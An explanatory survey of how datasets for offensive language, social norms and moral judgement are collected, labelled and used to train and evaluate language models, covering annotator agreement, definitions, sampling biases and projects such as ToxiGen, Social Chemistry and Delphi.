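# Crowd-sourced and community-annotated datasets for judging offensive language, social norms and safety in language models

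## What these datasets are and what they are used for

Datasets for judging offensive language, social norms and safety are collections of human judgments about text. The people who label, rate or write the items are called annotators or raters. Developers train and test language models on thousands or millions of these items, which influence much of what the models flag as offensive, wrong or unsafe. Many annotators are crowd workers, whom dataset makers recruit through online platforms and usually pay per task.

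These datasets fall into three groups. For labelled offensive text, annotators mark existing posts and comments as toxic, hateful, threatening and so on. (Toxicity is an umbrella word for rude, abusive or hateful text, and its definition varies between datasets.) For collections of social norms, annotators write down rules of conduct, such as "it is rude to read a friend's messages", or judge whether an action was acceptable. Preference data record which of several model answers a person liked best. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides annotation work into labelling, production of new data and evaluation, which match the three groups fairly closely. Drawing on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers, the paper argues more broadly that all annotation is a form of measurement. A team defines a concept (the construct), turns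 the definition into a question with instructions and permitted answers, puts the question to annotators, and should then check whether the results are repeatable and correct.

### One comment, from collection to stored label

A researcher building a dataset of toxic comments from a news site might use software that collects a comment like this invented one, posted under an article about a gay bar closing: "Us queers said this would happen, you clowns." The software would save the comment without the username, the article or the earlier comment it replies to.

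Three crowd workers, Ana, Ben and Carla, then see the sentence and a question about it. The question might resemble one that *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) put to language models. It defines a toxic comment as one rude or unreasonable enough that it might make the reader leave the discussion, and it offers four answers (very toxic, toxic, hard to say, not toxic). Ana takes "queers" for a slur and answers "toxic". Ben doesn't object to that word but finds "clowns" insulting, so he also answers "toxic". Carla, who is queer, reads the sentence as someone teasing friends and answers "not toxic".

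By majority vote, a common way of merging answers, the comment enters the dataset as toxic, and this single answer is called the aggregated label. *Ex Machina* (2016), a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages, also used majority vote. At least ten annotators read each comment, and it counted as an attack if most of them said so. Some datasets store a fraction instead. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) describes 1.8 million comments from a platform that closed in 2017, each with the share of its annotators, usually ten, who gave a positive answer. The invented comment would get 0.67. A reader could tell that somebody dissented, but not that it was Carla, or that Ana and Ben had objected to different words.

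### Three uses of the label

Developers can use the labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. The classifier learns to predict how annotators would label new comments. If it is trained on the invented comment and enough others like it, it may come to treat "queers" as a sign of toxicity, because the stored label doesn't link Ben's vote to the other word.

Some of these classifiers filter the text that a language model first learns from. *Dolma* (2024) describes the cleaning of a three-trillion-token training corpus (a token is a word or a piece of one). The researchers trained a "hate" detector on forum comments that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had released with labels such as threat, insult and identity hate. They counted a comment as harmless if it had no label or only the label "obscene", and put the rest in the "hate" class, including comments marked only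 as insults. *Apertus* (2025) reports a different rule for a multilingual model. A classifier for each language scores the documents, and the developers discard the 5% with the highest scores, however much toxic text that language's documents contain.

Other classifiers work as guard models, which screen what users send to a language model or what it sends back. Developers still use human labels to train them. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained Bielik Guard on 6,885 Polish texts with more than 60,000 individual ratings.

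The label can also shape what a language model writes. During training, a reward model scores the language model's answers, and the language model shifts towards answers that score well. Most reward models are now trained on preference data, but a toxicity classifier can also be used. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained one on about 1.8 million labelled comments from Jigsaw and used its scores to retrain a small version of GPT-2. Earlier classifiers often flagged harmless text as toxic because it mentioned a minority, and a language model trained with such a classifier learns to avoid the subject, so they designed their reward model to reduce that bias. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), the researchers took scores directly from Perspective API, Jigsaw's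 public toxicity-scoring service, instead of training their own classifier. The reward for a complete answer was one minus its toxicity score. In a finer-grained version, the reward for each new sentence was the amount by which it lowered the toxicity score of the text so far, and was negative if the score rose.

Finally, benchmarks use the labels as correct answers. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) includes a test built on the Civil Comments data. The model is given a comment and the question "Is the passage above toxic?", and its answer, "True" or "False", counts as correct if it matches the stored label. A model that classified the invented comment as Carla did would be marked wrong.

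### Crowds, communities and the people affected

Carla was one of the three by chance. In *Web(er) of Hate*, a survey of 135 hate speech datasets, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) use "crowdsourcing" to mean a large pool of annotators whom nobody has picked by hand. In *Whose Ground Truth?*, Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) write that those who commission the work often select crowd workers by quality metrics and seldom by knowledge or lived experience, and that the platforms present workers as interchangeable.

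A community-annotated dataset takes its labels or items from people chosen because they belong to the group concerned. Some researchers use the term more loosely. Wróbel and colleagues call their Polish data community-annotated because more than 1,500 volunteers answered a public call, but these volunteers were an unpaid crowd, and the recruitment did not favour the groups that hateful texts attack. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset for African languages, is closer to the strict definition. Its makers recruited annotators through an African AI community, and native speakers did the labelling. These annotators share a language with the people concerned, but they may not belong to the minorities that other speakers of that language abuse.

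The case for choosing annotators by group is that experience can be a kind of expertise. Denton and colleagues cite survey evidence that, among people who have suffered online abuse, women are more likely than men to recognise it as abuse. They also caution that relevant experience does not always correspond to demographic group, and that a dataset meant to record a platform's written policy may need annotators who set their own experience aside.

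An affected community is a group whose members are targets of the speech being judged, or whose own speech is being judged. The same group can be both. For example, a classifier could harm queer people by allowing the invented comment when a hostile stranger wrote it, or by removing it when a queer person wrote it.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, looked for removals of the second kind in four filters and three guard models. Among web sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Meta's Llama Guard called 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people unsafe, against 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%, respectively. Two linguistics students read a subset of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure may not hold for flagged sentences in general,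 because the researchers deliberately over-sampled sentences on which the systems disagreed. The sentences mention these groups but were not necessarily written by their members, so the study is only indirect evidence about whose speech is removed.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators give the same answer, corrected for chance. The correction is necessary because two people who answered blindly would still coincide on many items. For two annotators, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

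kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose Ana and Ben label the same 100 comments, and Ana flags 40 while Ben flags 30. They both flag 23 and both pass 53, so they agree on 76%. If they had flagged comments at random at those rates, they would both have flagged about 12 (0.40 × 0.30) and both passed about 42 (0.60 × 0.70), so chance agreement is 54%. Kappa is then (0.76 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.48.

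Another pair agrees on 74% of comments, which is almost as high, but these two annotators flag only 25% and 24% of comments. Because both pass most comments, they would agree on 63% by chance, so their kappa is 0.11 / 0.37, or about 0.30. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement. It works for any number of annotators, including those who saw different items, and for rating scales, where it can treat a small difference between ratings as a smaller disagreement than a large one.

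In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, the two students agreed on 85% of their decisions, but kappa was only 0.46, which implies chance agreement of around 72%. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), on a safety dataset for models that handle more than text, reports 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.82 for the choice between warning the user and sending a case for review, which implies chance agreement of only about 51%. This kappa somewhat overstates the annotators' agreement, since it covers only cases in which both had already chosen one of those two actions; over all four permitted actions they agreed on 85.5%. Chance-corrected measures become unstable when one answer is very rare, and Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, warn that alpha can even be negative when annotators do not seriously disagree.

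Agreement scores near 0.5 are common for offensive language. The Wikipedia comments in *Ex Machina* reached an alpha of 0.45. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) quotes a kappa of 0.46 for the hate speech dataset HateXplain. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) gives 0.50 for sorting tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, measured with a version of kappa for several annotators.

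### What low agreement can mean

The most obvious explanation for disagreement between annotators is carelessness. They tire, skim, or pick out keywords instead of reading. Giving people the same item twice tests for this directly. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. People who contradict themselves that often are unlikely to agree closely with each other. Yet few papers report this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

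The question may also be at fault. Harvey and colleagues distinguish instructions that leave the answer open from items that contain too little information to settle it, and the invented comment has both problems. Ana had no instructions on whether a group's own use of a slur counts as toxic, and she saw the comment without the thread that might have shown who was speaking. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) uses the reclaimed slur as its example of an input that nobody can judge without knowing who wrote it. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) observes that annotators infer missing context, and they may do so in different ways. Agreement also depends on how fine a distinction the question requires. In *HateBR* (2021), a set of Brazilian Instagram comments, annotators reached a kappa of 0.75 on whether a comment was offensive but only 0.47 on how offensive it was.

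Some disagreements would remain after any retraining or rewording, because people hold different views of what is offensive. The most useful evidence on how common these are comes from *ToxiREX* (2026), whose annotators reviewed and sorted their own disagreements. They had first given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected slips and counted answers that could both be right as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and the annotators usually accepted that the other reading was valid. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) adds that the answers on low-agreement comments are not random and that these comments still help to train a classifier.

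Teams can do harm when they mistake the cause of low agreement between annotators. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, when an ambiguous task was the more likely cause. *AfriGuard* instead told annotators in languages with low scores that agreement was low and asked them to review their answers, without saying which ones were in dispute. Agreement on safe versus unsafe became nearly perfect. The annotators may have corrected mistakes, or some may have moved towards the answers they expected from colleagues, and the final score doesn't show which.

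High agreement does not prove that a label is right either, since annotators can all misread a concept in the same way. If Carla were replaced by someone who shares Ana's view of the word "queers", the annotators would unanimously label the invented comment toxic, even though its text would be the same. It therefore matters, for any of these datasets, whose judgement the stored label records. The label for this comment records the judgement of Ana and Ben, who reached it for unrelated reasons when answering a question that someone else had written.

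## Collecting and labelling offensive language

Dataset makers have to find offensive text before anyone can label it, and most of what people write online is harmless. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) put the share of abusive tweets at between 0.1% and 3%, depending on the kind of abuse. In *Ex Machina*, annotators found personal attacks in 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 Wikipedia comments, or about 340 attacks. With ten answers per comment, the researchers collected more than 1,000 answers for each attack they found. Training a classifier takes thousands of examples, so dataset makers usually search where they expect abuse. They then decide what counts as offensive, write instructions and collect answers.

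### Seven datasets and where their texts came from

In *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) first searched Twitter by hand for slurs and common terms about minorities. They then chose 17 search terms based on the words that recurred in hateful tweets. Some were insults and others were topics, such as "immigrant" and "MKR", the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. The searches returned 136,052 tweets over two months. The two researchers labelled about an eighth of these themselves, without crowd workers, and a gender studies student reviewed their labels.

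*Ex Machina* supplemented a random sample of comments with comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block. Of these added comments, 16.9% were attacks, and they account for more than 97% of the attacks in the finished dataset.

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, started from HateBase, an online list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They found 33,458 Twitter users who had used a listed term, downloaded those users' 85.4 million tweets, and randomly sampled about 25,000 that contained a term. The list was poor at identifying hate speech, since crowd workers, by majority vote, labelled only 5% of the sampled tweets as hate speech and 76% as offensive but not hate speech. Some of the rest were included because HateBase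 listed words like "bird" and "charlie".

Founta and colleagues wanted a sample closer to ordinary Twitter. They collected 32 million tweets over eleven days in 2017, took 70,000 at random, and added 10,000 that contained an offensive word and that sentiment software had scored as strongly negative. When they pooled 10,000 random tweets with 10,000 added ones, roughly 35% of all answers were "abusive" answers about the added tweets, and about 4% were "abusive" or "hateful" answers about the random tweets.

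Another remedy is to use a larger dataset. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) released the Civil Comments data, a set of 1.8 million comments, of which 8% (about 144,000) are toxic. Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service, Perspective API, draws on these data and the Wikipedia comments.

For *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) collected posts from places known for offensive material: white-supremacist sites, Reddit forums for cruel jokes, and forums that Reddit had banned. They also reused 16,688 tweets from the three Twitter datasets above, so more than a third of their posts were shaped by how other researchers had searched. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to write most of their text instead of searching for it.

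| Dataset | Texts | Selection | Labels | Answers per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 16,914 tweets | 17 search terms | racist, sexist, neither | the researchers' own, plus one reviewer |
| *Ex Machina* | 115,737 Wikipedia comments | random, plus blocked users | personal attack or not, and its target | at least 10 |
| Davidson and colleagues | 24,802 tweets | HateBase terms | hate speech, offensive, neither | at least 3 |
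| Founta and colleagues | 80,000 tweets | random, plus negative tweets with offensive words | abusive, hateful, normal, spam | 5 |
| Borkan and colleagues | 1.8 million news-site comments | one platform's comments | four levels of toxicity, plus subtypes | usually 10 |
| Sap and colleagues | 44,671 posts | offensive forums, hate sites, older datasets | offensiveness, intent, sexual content, target group, implied stereotype, speaker's membership of the group | 3 |
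| Hartvigsen and colleagues | 274,186 generated statements | GPT-3 prompts about 13 groups | toxic or benign, according to the prompt | none for most |

Some of the annotator counts in the last column are uncertain. For Civil Comments, *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* reports ten annotators per comment and more than 100 for some, whereas *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) reports an average of three to ten and a maximum of about a thousand. According to *HateCheck* (2020), 92% of the tweets of Davidson and colleagues were labelled by exactly three workers, the minimum.

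### What the search leaves in the data

Keyword search is still the most common method. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed in 2025, 73 used it, 26 collected what people posted to particular pages or forums, and 25 collected the output of particular users. (Many combined methods.)

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, showed that the topics in a dataset can badly mislead a classifier trained on it. They listed the words most strongly associated with abuse in two datasets, both from Twitter so that the platform could not explain any difference. In Founta and colleagues' data, the top ten were nearly all swearwords and slurs. In Waseem and Hovy's data, they included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because many of the sexist tweets were about women commenting on football. They then trained a classifier on the Waseem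 and Hovy data and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, though at most 5% were.

Neither "football" nor "sport" was among the 17 search terms. A few very active accounts may have introduced these words, since one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets and two others wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) had already reported this concentration and concluded that the data represented the output of a few users rather than racism on Twitter. A classifier can score well on such data by learning which subjects one person writes about most.

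Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem, because the test tweets come from the same search as the training tweets. On the Waseem and Hovy data, the classifier had an F1 score of 80.5. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are abusive with the share of abusive texts that the classifier flags, and a perfect score is 100. Deleting 25 harmless topic words from the tweets lowered the score to 74.7. When Wiegand and colleagues tested on the tweets of Founta and colleagues, a classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data scored 60.9, and one trained on an extended version of the Wikipedia comments scored 85.8.

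The search method also affects how much implicit abuse a dataset contains, meaning abuse without slurs or swearwords, such as a politely stated stereotype. A search for slurs will miss most of it. Davidson and colleagues found that their classifier did poorly on hateful tweets that lacked the usual terms, and they recommended looking for hateful training texts without relying on keywords. Searching for topic words instead of slurs can also bring in more implicit abuse. Wiegand and colleagues measured the share of abusive posts that contained a word from a lexicon of abusive terms. It was 76% in Founta and colleagues' dataset, which used near-random sampling, but only 44% in Waseem and Hovy's, which was collected by topic. However, the topic search also tied the abuse in the dataset to those topics.

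The names of minorities are among the words that become associated with abuse. Hartvigsen and colleagues cite a count in which over 93% of the posts mentioning Jewish people in *Social Bias Frames* are toxic. Such figures are to be expected from hate sites and joke forums, but ordinary comments show a milder imbalance. In Civil Comments, 28% of the comments that mention gay people are toxic, compared with 8% overall.

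*ToxiGen* was an attempt to solve both problems at once. For each of 13 groups, Hartvigsen and colleagues gathered benign sentences from news and blogs and toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They showed GPT-3 a few sentences of one kind, and it continued with similar ones. This gave them nearly equal numbers of toxic and benign statements about every group, and 98% of all the statements contain no profanity or slurs. For 14,174 statements they also used a procedure called ALICE, which steers GPT-3 towards text that an existing toxicity classifier gets wrong. GPT-3 writes one token at a time, and ALICE scores each candidate for the next token:

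score = 0.5 × log(probability of the token according to GPT-3) + 0.5 × log(probability of the wrong class according to the classifier)

The wrong class is "benign" after toxic examples and "toxic" after benign ones, so high-scoring text is both fluent and misleading to the classifier.

The labels are weak because they record the kind of examples used to prompt GPT-3, not anyone's judgement of its output. Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that steering a toxic prompt towards a "benign" score sometimes produces a benign statement, but the label stays "toxic". Annotators who checked part of the data considered 94.5% of the toxic examples hate speech, which suggests that mislabelled statements are a minority. Other researchers have since relabelled some of the statements.

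### Competing definitions

Of the 135 datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 23 had no definition of what they measured, 71 used a borrowed one, and 41 had their own. Most definitions name the grounds of the hatred, such as race or religion, but only 36% mention the speaker's intent.

The comment that Ana, Ben and Carla read ("Us queers said this would happen, you clowns") would be labelled differently in different datasets. *Ex Machina* asked whether a comment contains a personal attack or harassment, and its first option covered attacks on the recipient, such as "you suck". "You clowns" fits that option well, and the word "queers" hardly matters. Davidson and colleagues defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is intended to insult, humiliate or be derogatory to its members, and they told workers that a word alone, however offensive, does not make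 a tweet hate speech. Under those instructions the comment is probably "offensive" at most. Waseem and Hovy used eleven criteria, including using a sexist or racial slur, stereotyping a minority, and supporting a "problematic" hashtag. None of the eleven clearly applies to the comment.

Sap and colleagues asked whether a post could be "offensive to anyone" because earlier work had found that this wording catches more offensive posts than narrower questions do. Ana's reaction to "queers" would be enough to justify a yes. Carla could also say yes with someone like Ana in mind, even if she found nothing wrong with the comment herself. Her label would then be a prediction about other people, and a developer would be wrong to read it as her own opinion.

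Some teams chose their wording by measuring agreement between annotators. *Ex Machina* tested several versions of its question on 1,000 comments and kept the one with the highest agreement. Founta and colleagues began with seven labels, including "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive". Between ten and twenty workers labelled each of 88 inappropriate tweets, and they rarely agreed on which label applied. The definitions overlapped heavily (both "offensive" and "abusive" language were "strongly impolite"), so the researchers merged the three labels into "abusive". Merging labels is sensible if workers cannot tell them apart, but a question can also produce high agreement because it is easier than the one the researchers cared about.

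Workers may not follow a written definition. In Davidson and colleagues' data, they tended to label racist and homophobic slurs as hate speech but sexist ones as only offensive, although the definition makes no exception for slurs against women. They also applied the hate speech label to a tweet that asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist" Redskins, apparently because they had skimmed it and noticed only the name. Many tweets in the sample contain terms that some African Americans use in everyday conversation, which is one way classifiers come to associate a dialect with toxicity.

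Differences in definition matter most when researchers combine or convert datasets. To get a yes-or-no label from the data of Davidson and colleagues, *HateCheck* merged "offensive" with "neither", so 19,190 offensive tweets were labelled non-hateful. Wiegand and colleagues instead treated every subtype of abuse in their datasets as one category, so they would presumably have labelled the same tweets abusive.

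Wang and colleagues argue that no single definition can cover hate speech, although an earlier survey they cite favoured shared frameworks. They recommend that each definition suit its dataset's purpose and that researchers write down their assumptions. For anyone using a dataset to train a filter, written assumptions are the more urgent need. A narrow definition does little harm if users know about it, but users have to guess the definition behind 17% of the surveyed datasets.

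### Reporting a view or applying a rule

Even with a clear definition, a team has to decide whether it wants annotators' own opinions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instruction. Annotators given descriptive instructions report their own views, as in an opinion survey, while those given prescriptive instructions set their own views aside and apply somebody else's rule.

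To compare descriptive and prescriptive annotation, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 crowd workers in the UK, divided them at random into three groups of 20, and gave every group the same 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines to consult. A control group got the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it.

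| Group | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Rule with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Rule with short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third row is the most useful for judging existing datasets, because many annotators get roughly a one-sentence definition. Workers given such a definition agreed with each other no more than workers asked for their personal opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about. Workers with the short definition seem to have fallen back on their own views.

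The size of the effect may differ on other data. Röttger and colleagues used only tweets on which the original three workers had split two to one, so agreement without guidelines was likely to be low. The high agreement in the second group also does not show that its members applied the guidelines as their writers intended.

Descriptive instructions preserve information about how opinions vary. The answers can show that a remark offends young people more than old people, or that nearly everyone condemns it, and developers can use the spread of answers to estimate how many users would accept a model's decision. But Röttger and colleagues say that a representative picture of opinion on a single text would take dozens or hundreds of annotators from the population of interest, and they mention a study that had 641 annotators but only 15 texts. Mistakes are also hard to detect in descriptive answers,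 since a careless answer looks the same as an unusual opinion.

Prescriptive instructions suit a company that has to enforce a policy consistently. When annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, and the team can correct whichever it is. Outsiders can also read the written rule and object to it. However, rules are hard to write. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages in 2021, and even guidelines that long leave gaps that annotators fill with their own judgement. Someone must also choose whose view the rules express, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this can shut out minority views if marginalised people have no part in it. Rules also go out of date. Wang and colleagues point out that Meta and X have both changed their policies on transphobic speech, so labels that followed an old policy may contradict the new one.

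Röttger and colleagues do not consider either approach better in general, but they criticise datasets that follow neither, which are no use as surveys and do not apply a consistent rule. They put the datasets of Waseem and Hovy and of Davidson and colleagues in this group, because the instructions for both contain criteria that leave much to the annotator's judgement, such as whether a hashtag is "problematic" or what the author intended.

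Later work offers practical advice based on this distinction. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive guidelines for content moderation and suggests that descriptive projects use a looser definition with fewer criteria. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that even prescriptive datasets usually omit the reason for each label, and proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each text. A developer could then have seen that Ana and Ben called the invented comment toxic for different reasons.

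### Text without its conversation

Most of the labels described so far are judgements of a text on its own. When an outside reviewer checked Waseem and Hovy's labels, agreement was high (a kappa of 0.84), but 85% of the disagreements concerned sexism, and most of these depended on context or the lack of it. For example, one tweet complained of horrible lemon tarts under the cooking show's hashtag. The researchers had labelled it sexist, but the reviewer disagreed, seeing no sign of sexism in the text.

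Some categories are hard to judge without context. Founta and colleagues dropped "cyberbullying" partly because bullying involves repetition, which a single tweet cannot show. Sap and colleagues tried to recover the speaker's identity by asking workers whether the author seemed to belong to the group that the post mentioned. Carla's reading of the invented comment relies on this information. Workers gave the same answer 94% of the time, but mainly because "yes" was so rare. Corrected for chance, agreement was only 0.17 (Krippendorff's alpha), the lowest of the scores they report. Sap and colleagues had also left out tweets that replied to someone, so workers had little besides the wording to base their answers on.

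*ToxiREX*, from 2026, collects Reddit comments in six languages about fifteen major events, such as the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, and has annotators judge them in the context of their conversations. Showing an entire discussion would have been impractical, so the researchers cut discussions into chains of replies, at least three comments long and ideally about five. Annotators saw the original post and one chain with a single comment highlighted, much as they would have seen it on Reddit.

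The questions are different too. After some initial screening, annotators describe what the comment implies instead of picking a category such as "hate speech". They record whom it is about, whether it attributes a situation, a quality or a behaviour to them, whether that is positive or negative, and whether it lies in the future. They also record the author's attitude to the claim. Researchers can then translate the answers into an existing definition. A threat, for example, is an intention to put a person or group in a negative situation in the future. This avoids committing the whole dataset to one definition of toxicity, but each comment takes annotators far more work. Native speakers labelled just under 3,000 comments, and the language model GPT-4o labelled the 125,000 training comments.

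*ToxiREX* also relies on an imperfect method of finding offensive text. Its researchers had GPT-4o judge whether comments were hate speech, with the conversation included in the prompt, and kept the roughly 10% of comment chains that it flagged. They expected to miss little, because language models tend to flag too much. Unlike a word list, a model can recognise some abuse that contains no slur, but human annotators never saw the abusive chains that GPT-4o failed to flag.

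## Collecting social norms and moral judgements

Annotators can label offensive posts that already exist, but many social norms have never been written down. Most people would call it rude to run a blender at five in the morning, for example, though few have read a rule against it. Researchers therefore ask people to write such rules themselves. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected about 292,000 rules this way, and several later datasets and models build on them.

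### From a situation to a rule

Forbes and colleagues prompted workers with about 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 32,000 were titles of posts on r/confessions, a Reddit forum for personal admissions. Another 30,000 were titles from r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was in the wrong. The rest were 30,000 sentences from ROCStories, a collection of short everyday stories, and 12,000 headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. The researchers left out the forum posts and votes, so a worker might see only the title "not wanting to hangout with sick girlfriend".

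For each situation, a worker wrote between one and five "rules of thumb". A rule had to contain an action and a judgement of it, as in "It's mean to squash someone's dreams", and had to explain good and bad behaviour as if to a five-year-old. It also had to make sense on its own and apply to other situations. For a prompt about not tipping a cashier last Tuesday, "It's rude to be cheap" was too vague under the guidelines, and any rule that mentioned last Tuesday was too specific. The guidelines' example of a good rule was that people usually don't need to tip cashiers in shops.

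The rules average ten words, and about 260,000 of the 292,000 are unique. Only 137 workers, screened by a paid quiz and a manual review of their first rules, wrote them, an average of more than 2,000 each. Nearly all the workers had lived in the United States for at least ten years, and the researchers present the rules as norms of English-speaking North America. Because people post on the source forums about things they regret or argue over, norms that nobody breaks seldom appear.

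### One rule taken apart

One of the r/AmITheAsshole titles is about wanting to uninvite a friend, or former friend, from a wedding for badmouthing the marriage. Workers wrote several rules for it, including that whoever pays for a celebration may choose the guests, that it is reasonable to withdraw an invitation from someone who is no longer a friend, and that it is tacky to turn people away after inviting them. The dataset includes all of these rules, even though some conflict.

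Next, a worker (usually not the one who wrote the rule) splits the rule into its action and its judgement and answers questions about each. The table applies the main questions to the rule about tackiness. The last column gives illustrative answers that are not from the dataset.

| Question | Permitted answers | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the action? | free text | telling guests they can't come after inviting them |
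| What is the judgement? | free text | it's tacky |
| What kind of rule is it? | morality, social norm, advice, "it is what it is" | social norm |
| Which moral concerns does it involve? | care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity | care, loyalty |
| Who should follow it? | anyone in the situation | the narrator |
| Is that person doing the action? | five options from "explicitly not" to "explicit" | hypothetical, since the narrator only wants to |
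| How good or bad is the action, according to the rule? | five options from very bad to very good | bad |
| How many people would agree? | under 1%, 5–25%, about 50%, 75–90%, over 90% | about 50% |
| How legal is the action where you live? | illegal, tolerated, legal | legal |
| How much cultural pressure do you feel about it? | five options from strongly against to strongly for | against |

Workers answer separate questions about moral judgement and cultural pressure because the two can differ. Forbes and colleagues found that workers rated some actions as good or bad but left them to individual choice, and rated others as morally neutral but subject to strong cultural pressure.

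The answers also differ in whose view they record. For the judgement, annotators report what the rule's writer meant, even if they disagree. The questions on legality and pressure concern the annotator's own surroundings. Annotators are never asked whether they themselves think the rule is right, and they can register disagreement only by lowering their estimate of how many people would agree with it. A low estimate could therefore come from someone who rejects the rule or from someone who accepts it but expects others not to.

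Forbes and colleagues then trained language models to write rules for new situations. Human raters scored the relevance of the best model's rules at about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 3. The models were much worse at following instructions about a rule's attributes. For example, when the researchers specified the cultural pressure that an action should carry, the best score was 0.42 out of 1.

### Other ways of collecting verdicts

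Researchers have built several other datasets of moral judgements, some of which *Can machines learn morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) later combined with Social Chemistry. Scruples also draws on r/AmITheAsshole, but it uses about 32,000 full posts with the community's verdicts. In another part of Scruples, annotators read short descriptions of two actions and choose the less ethical one, which they can do without deciding whether either action is acceptable.

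ETHICS has separate sections for justice, duties, virtues, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. The commonsense section contains short scenarios by crowd workers and longer ones from Reddit, each with a verdict on what the narrator did. It deliberately excludes divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment, so annotators should agree on most answers, but a model's score is weak evidence of how it would handle a real dilemma.

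For *Moral Stories*, workers start from a *Social Chemistry* rule and write a seven-sentence story around it. The story has a setting, a character with an intention, one action that achieves the intention while respecting the rule, and another that achieves it by breaking the rule. Each action has a consequence. The "moral" and "immoral" labels come from the writing instructions, much as *ToxiGen*'s labels came from its prompts.

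NormBank (Ziems et al., 2023) ties each norm to a setting and to the roles of the people in it. For example, taking food into a restaurant's kitchen is normal for a waiter but odd for a customer, a difference that a rule of thumb without a setting would not capture.

### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

Jiang and colleagues merged Social Chemistry, Scruples, ETHICS, Moral Stories and Social Bias Frames into the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million judgements, about 87% of them from Social Chemistry. They used it to train Delphi, a model that gives a moral verdict on whatever situation a user types in.

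The total is several times the number of judgements that people made, because software rewrote each one in several forms. The action "change plans if there's a good reason" appears as a phrase and as a question, with and without the situation that prompted it. Each action has four forms, so Social Chemistry's 971,620 examples of this type come from about 243,000 actions. The software also turned rules into yes-or-no items by reversing them. For example, the rule that turning down unwanted trips is okay became the statement that doing so is wrong, with the answer "no, it's ok". Offensive posts from *Social Bias Frames* also became actions, such as "saying we shouldn't lower our standards to hire women", with the label "bad".

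Delphi started as Unicorn, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5 further trained on commonsense questions. Jiang and colleagues then trained it on the Norm Bank to produce a category (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase such as "it's rude".

Delphi's reported accuracy of 92.8% is the average of two human evaluations, each on 1,000 test examples. In each, three crowd workers judged whether Delphi's phrases were plausible, and a majority approved of 91.2% of its answers about situations and 94.3% of its yes-or-no answers. On the stricter test of matching the stored category, Delphi scored 80.4%, compared with 40.6% for always guessing the most common one. OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 82.8% under the same human evaluation as Delphi, with 30 examples in its prompt. Its overall score of 60.2% came from a different scoring method, with no examples in the prompt.

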